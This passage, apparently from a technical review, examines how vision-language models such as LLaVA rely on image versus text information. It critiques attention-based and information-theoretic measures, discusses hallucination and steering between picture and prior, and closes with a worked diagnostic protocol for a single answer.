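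Prompt length could account for part of the pattern. LLaVA-1.5 always has 576 image tokens, so if attention is split the same way between image and text, a prompt with 40 text tokens has four times the MDI of one with 160. A short question may also contain fewer clues to the answer, leaving the model more dependent on the image. The groups may also be small, since the accuracies above are all multiples of five.

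Raising attention to the image in only the highest fifth would help decide between the two explanations. If the model is misallocating its attention, accuracy in that fifth should improve.

The pruning results also favour the second explanation. When Wu and colleagues removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, keeping those that the vision encoder attended to most, the MDI fell from 15.63 to 3.46, but accuracy hardly changed (33.23% to 33.70%). Removing 90% at random lowered the MDI about as much, to 3.49, but accuracy fell to 30.29%. In this experiment, the MDI tracked the number of image tokens and did not reflect whether the useful ones were kept.

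### Three measures against human judgement

Lin and colleagues also labelled their misinformation posts as image-reliant, text-reliant or balanced using Shapley values and a causal method, neither of which uses attention. The causal method separates the main object from the background and the key words from the rest of the text, then finds which part has the largest effect on a combined prediction. They combined these two labels with the attention-based one by majority vote.

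The table gives the percentage of labels that matched human annotators on 300 posts from each dataset.

| Method | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer flow | 65.7 | 50.3 |
| Shapley values | 71.7 | 48.7 |
| Causal method | 64.7 | 68.3 |
| Majority vote | 79.3 | 83.3 |
| Calling every post balanced | about 75 | 73.7 |

Each method alone did worse than labeling every post balanced. A large majority of posts are balanced, which favors that rule, so F1 averaged over the three labels is a fairer measure. On that measure, the flow score was the best single method on Fakeddit, at 54.5. On MMFakeBench it scored 27.9, slightly below the 28.3 for labeling every post balanced.

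One weakness of the Shapley labels is that they are unaffected by the result of the detector given both the image and the text. Lin and colleagues used separate detectors for the image, the text and the combination, and scored each only on whether it was right. Each label records which input gets more credit, and that depends only on whether the image detector and the text detector were right. When the researchers replaced the detectors with large models that were almost always right on MMFakeBench, every post there was labelled balanced.

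The labels also changed with the choice of detectors. Replacing the image-and-text detector lowered the vote's accuracy on MMFakeBench from 83.3% to 60.0%.

A masking test gives better evidence that the vote captures something about a model's behaviour. For MMFakeBench posts labelled as relying on text, hiding 60% of the text lowered one detector's accuracy from 66.1% to 37.6%, while hiding 60% of the image lowered it only to 60.0%. For posts labelled as relying on the image, hiding the image lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and hiding the text lowered it by 1.2. This detector helped produce the labels, so the test isn't fully independent.

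### What "language-unique" information contains

A different approach measures what the hidden states could reveal about the answer. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, average the image tokens' states into one vector and the question tokens' states into another at each layer. They then split the information that these vectors give about the answer $Y$:

$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

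$R$ is redundant information, present in both vectors. $U_V$ is information present only in the image vector, and $U_L$ is information present only in the question vector. $S$ is synergy, information available only from the two vectors together.

Averaged over six types of GQA question, the language-unique part made up about 82% of the total at the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the vision-unique part about 6%. The abstract reports synergy below 2%, but in the results table it averages 1.28 out of 22.28 bits, or nearly 6%, and is above 2% for every question type.

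Image information in the question tokens counts as language-unique if the image vector no longer reveals it, so the 82% doesn't mean that the answers came mainly from the text. Wu, Zhang and Zhou similarly describe visual evidence moving into language representations. The last-layer figures also measure what the states contain rather than what the model used, since the question tokens' final states can't affect the answer.

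Wu, Zhang and Zhou also blocked the visual-to-text flow in every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B, which leaves the question tokens with almost no way to receive image information. If the language-unique information came largely from the image, it should have dropped, but on relation questions it rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits. They interpret the rise as compensation. It could also mean that most of the language-unique information never came from the image, or that the estimates are unreliable.

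The absolute bit values are hard to interpret, and the paper recommends caution about them. A discrete answer with 1,000 equally likely values carries at most about 10 bits, but the totals for LLaVA-1.5-7B range from 13.6 to 32.0. This limit wouldn't apply if the target is the answer's logit, as the appendix defines it, but elsewhere the paper calls the target discrete.

### Hallucinated words and prior knowledge

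If hallucinations come from relying too little on the image, invented words should draw less on it than accurate ones. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, tested this by having InstructBLIP describe pictures in detail. They used Chefer and colleagues' relevancy scores to calculate the image's share for each word:

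$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\text{relevancy of all image tokens}}{\text{relevancy of all tokens}}$$

Hallucinated objects had a significantly lower share than real ones. The model was also less confident about them.

A word's position may explain some of the difference. The image's share fell as the descriptions got longer, and hallucinated words tended to come later. Part of that fall is probably automatic, since every new word adds a term to the share's denominator. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same position would be a better test.

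Some hallucinations depend on the image. Chen and colleagues searched for the image regions behind wrong yes-or-no answers about objects, and traced LLaVA-1.5's false report of a snowboard to a surfboard in the picture. InternVL3.5 overlooked a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but recognised it once they removed the head of the fork. Because a model can draw on the image and still misread it, hallucination can't be defined as a low image share.

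#### Steering between the picture and the prior

Other errors occur when a picture contradicts what the model has learned about the world. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, on which three models had almost zero accuracy. The researchers trained an image generator, using only ordinary photographs, to rebuild pictures from the models' final image tokens. Human annotators found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the rebuilt pictures. The image tokens therefore contained the leg count, and the errors arose in how the models used it.

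Li and colleagues then built pairs of prompts with the same image and question. In one prompt they told the model to consider only the image, and in the other they told it to ignore the image. In both cases, the models often failed to follow the instruction. For instance, a model shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image still answered "red" when asked for the rind's main colour.

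After fine-tuning the models on this task, the researchers found a direction $u$ in the last position's hidden state that controls the choice. They set the state's component along $u$ to a fixed value $c$:

$$\tilde h=(I-uu^{\top})h+c\,u$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $u$ has length 1. One value of $c$ favours the image and another favours prior knowledge. The same direction improved control in the original models, even without an instruction in the prompt.

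This edit exposes a problem with judging reliance by attention. It affects only the last position, after a chosen layer, so attention weights up to that layer stay the same. The visual-to-text flow measured by raw attention also stays the same at every depth, but the answer can switch from one based on the picture to one based on the prior.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) steers with features instead of a single direction. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then strengthens the 50 features that respond most to altered pictures and weakens the 50 that respond most to normal ones. In a separate experiment, patching hidden states across the whole sequence reversed the usual preference for the image or the prior in three models. Because the patch covers every position, the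 result can't show which tokens carried the evidence.

### A protocol for one suspect answer

Suppose a model is given the photograph of the red fire engine and correctly answers "red" to "What colour is the vehicle?" It may not have used the colour in the image. Four tests can show what the answer depends on and how that information reached the answer. The numbers below are invented values of the logit of "red" minus the logit of "yellow". This difference is +6 in the normal run.

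1. **Measure the flows.** Ask for a one-word reply, put the special tokens in their own group, and calculate saliency in every layer from the logit difference. Suppose the text-to-target flow is five times the visual-to-target flow, and the visual-to-text flow peaks in the middle layers. This would fit either a guess or a text-mediated route, but it suggests which layers to test.

2. **Swap the image.** Recolour the engine yellow and leave the rest of the photograph alone. If the difference falls to −4, the answer follows the colour in the picture. Recolouring something irrelevant, such as a parked bicycle, should change little. A run with an uninformative image shows what the model would guess, say +1.

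3. **Block the flows.** Cut off the text tokens, the target position and the special tokens from the image, first separately and then together. Kim and colleagues' averaged keys and values are a good way to do this. Suppose the difference is +2 with the visual-to-text flow blocked, +5.5 with the visual-to-target flow blocked, and +1 with everything blocked. The text tokens then supply most of what the model needs from the image. The last value should be close to the one for the uninformative image. If it isn't, the block itself may be disturbing the model.

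4. **Patch the hidden states.** Copy the text tokens' states from the yellow run into the red run at every layer. If the difference falls to −2, the patch has produced (6 + 2) / (6 + 4) = 80% of the effect of the full swap. Repeat with the image tokens and the special tokens, and patch single layers to see when the colour moves.

In this example, the large text-to-target flow was carrying the colour from the photograph. Other results call for other conclusions:

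| Image swap | Knockout | Patching from the yellow run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer becomes "yellow" | Blocking visual-to-text does the most damage | Answer follows the text tokens | Text-mediated route |
| Answer becomes "yellow" | Blocking visual-to-target does the most damage | Answer follows the image tokens until late layers | Direct route |
| Answer becomes "yellow" | Single blocks do little, but the joint block removes the effect | Answer follows one group | Several groups hold the colour, and the model favours one when they conflict |
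| Answer becomes "yellow" | Cutting the special tokens off from the image does the most damage | Special tokens change the answer | The colour passes through special tokens |
| Answer becomes "yellow" | Blocking visual-to-text does damage | Text tokens change nothing | The text helps find the vehicle, or the block disrupts the model |
| Answer stays "red", even with an uninformative image | No block matters | No patch matters | The model guesses from the question |
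| Answer stays "red", but changes with an uninformative image | Joint block does damage | No patch matters | The model recognises a fire engine and assumes its colour |

The last case needs a second swap, using a photograph of a blue van in the same place. This changes both the type of vehicle and the colour, so patching from that run can show how the model's recognition of a fire engine reaches the answer. The route may differ from the one for colour, because routes vary with the task even within one model.

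If the answer stays "red" when the engine is yellow, another useful check is whether the image tokens hold "yellow", for example with the word rankings that Veikherman and colleagues used. If they do, either the language model failed to pass the colour on or its prior overrode the colour. Patching the target position layer by layer can help distinguish the two. If the middle-layer states at that position from the yellow run push the answer towards "yellow" but the final ones don't, the colour reached the position and later layers overrode it.
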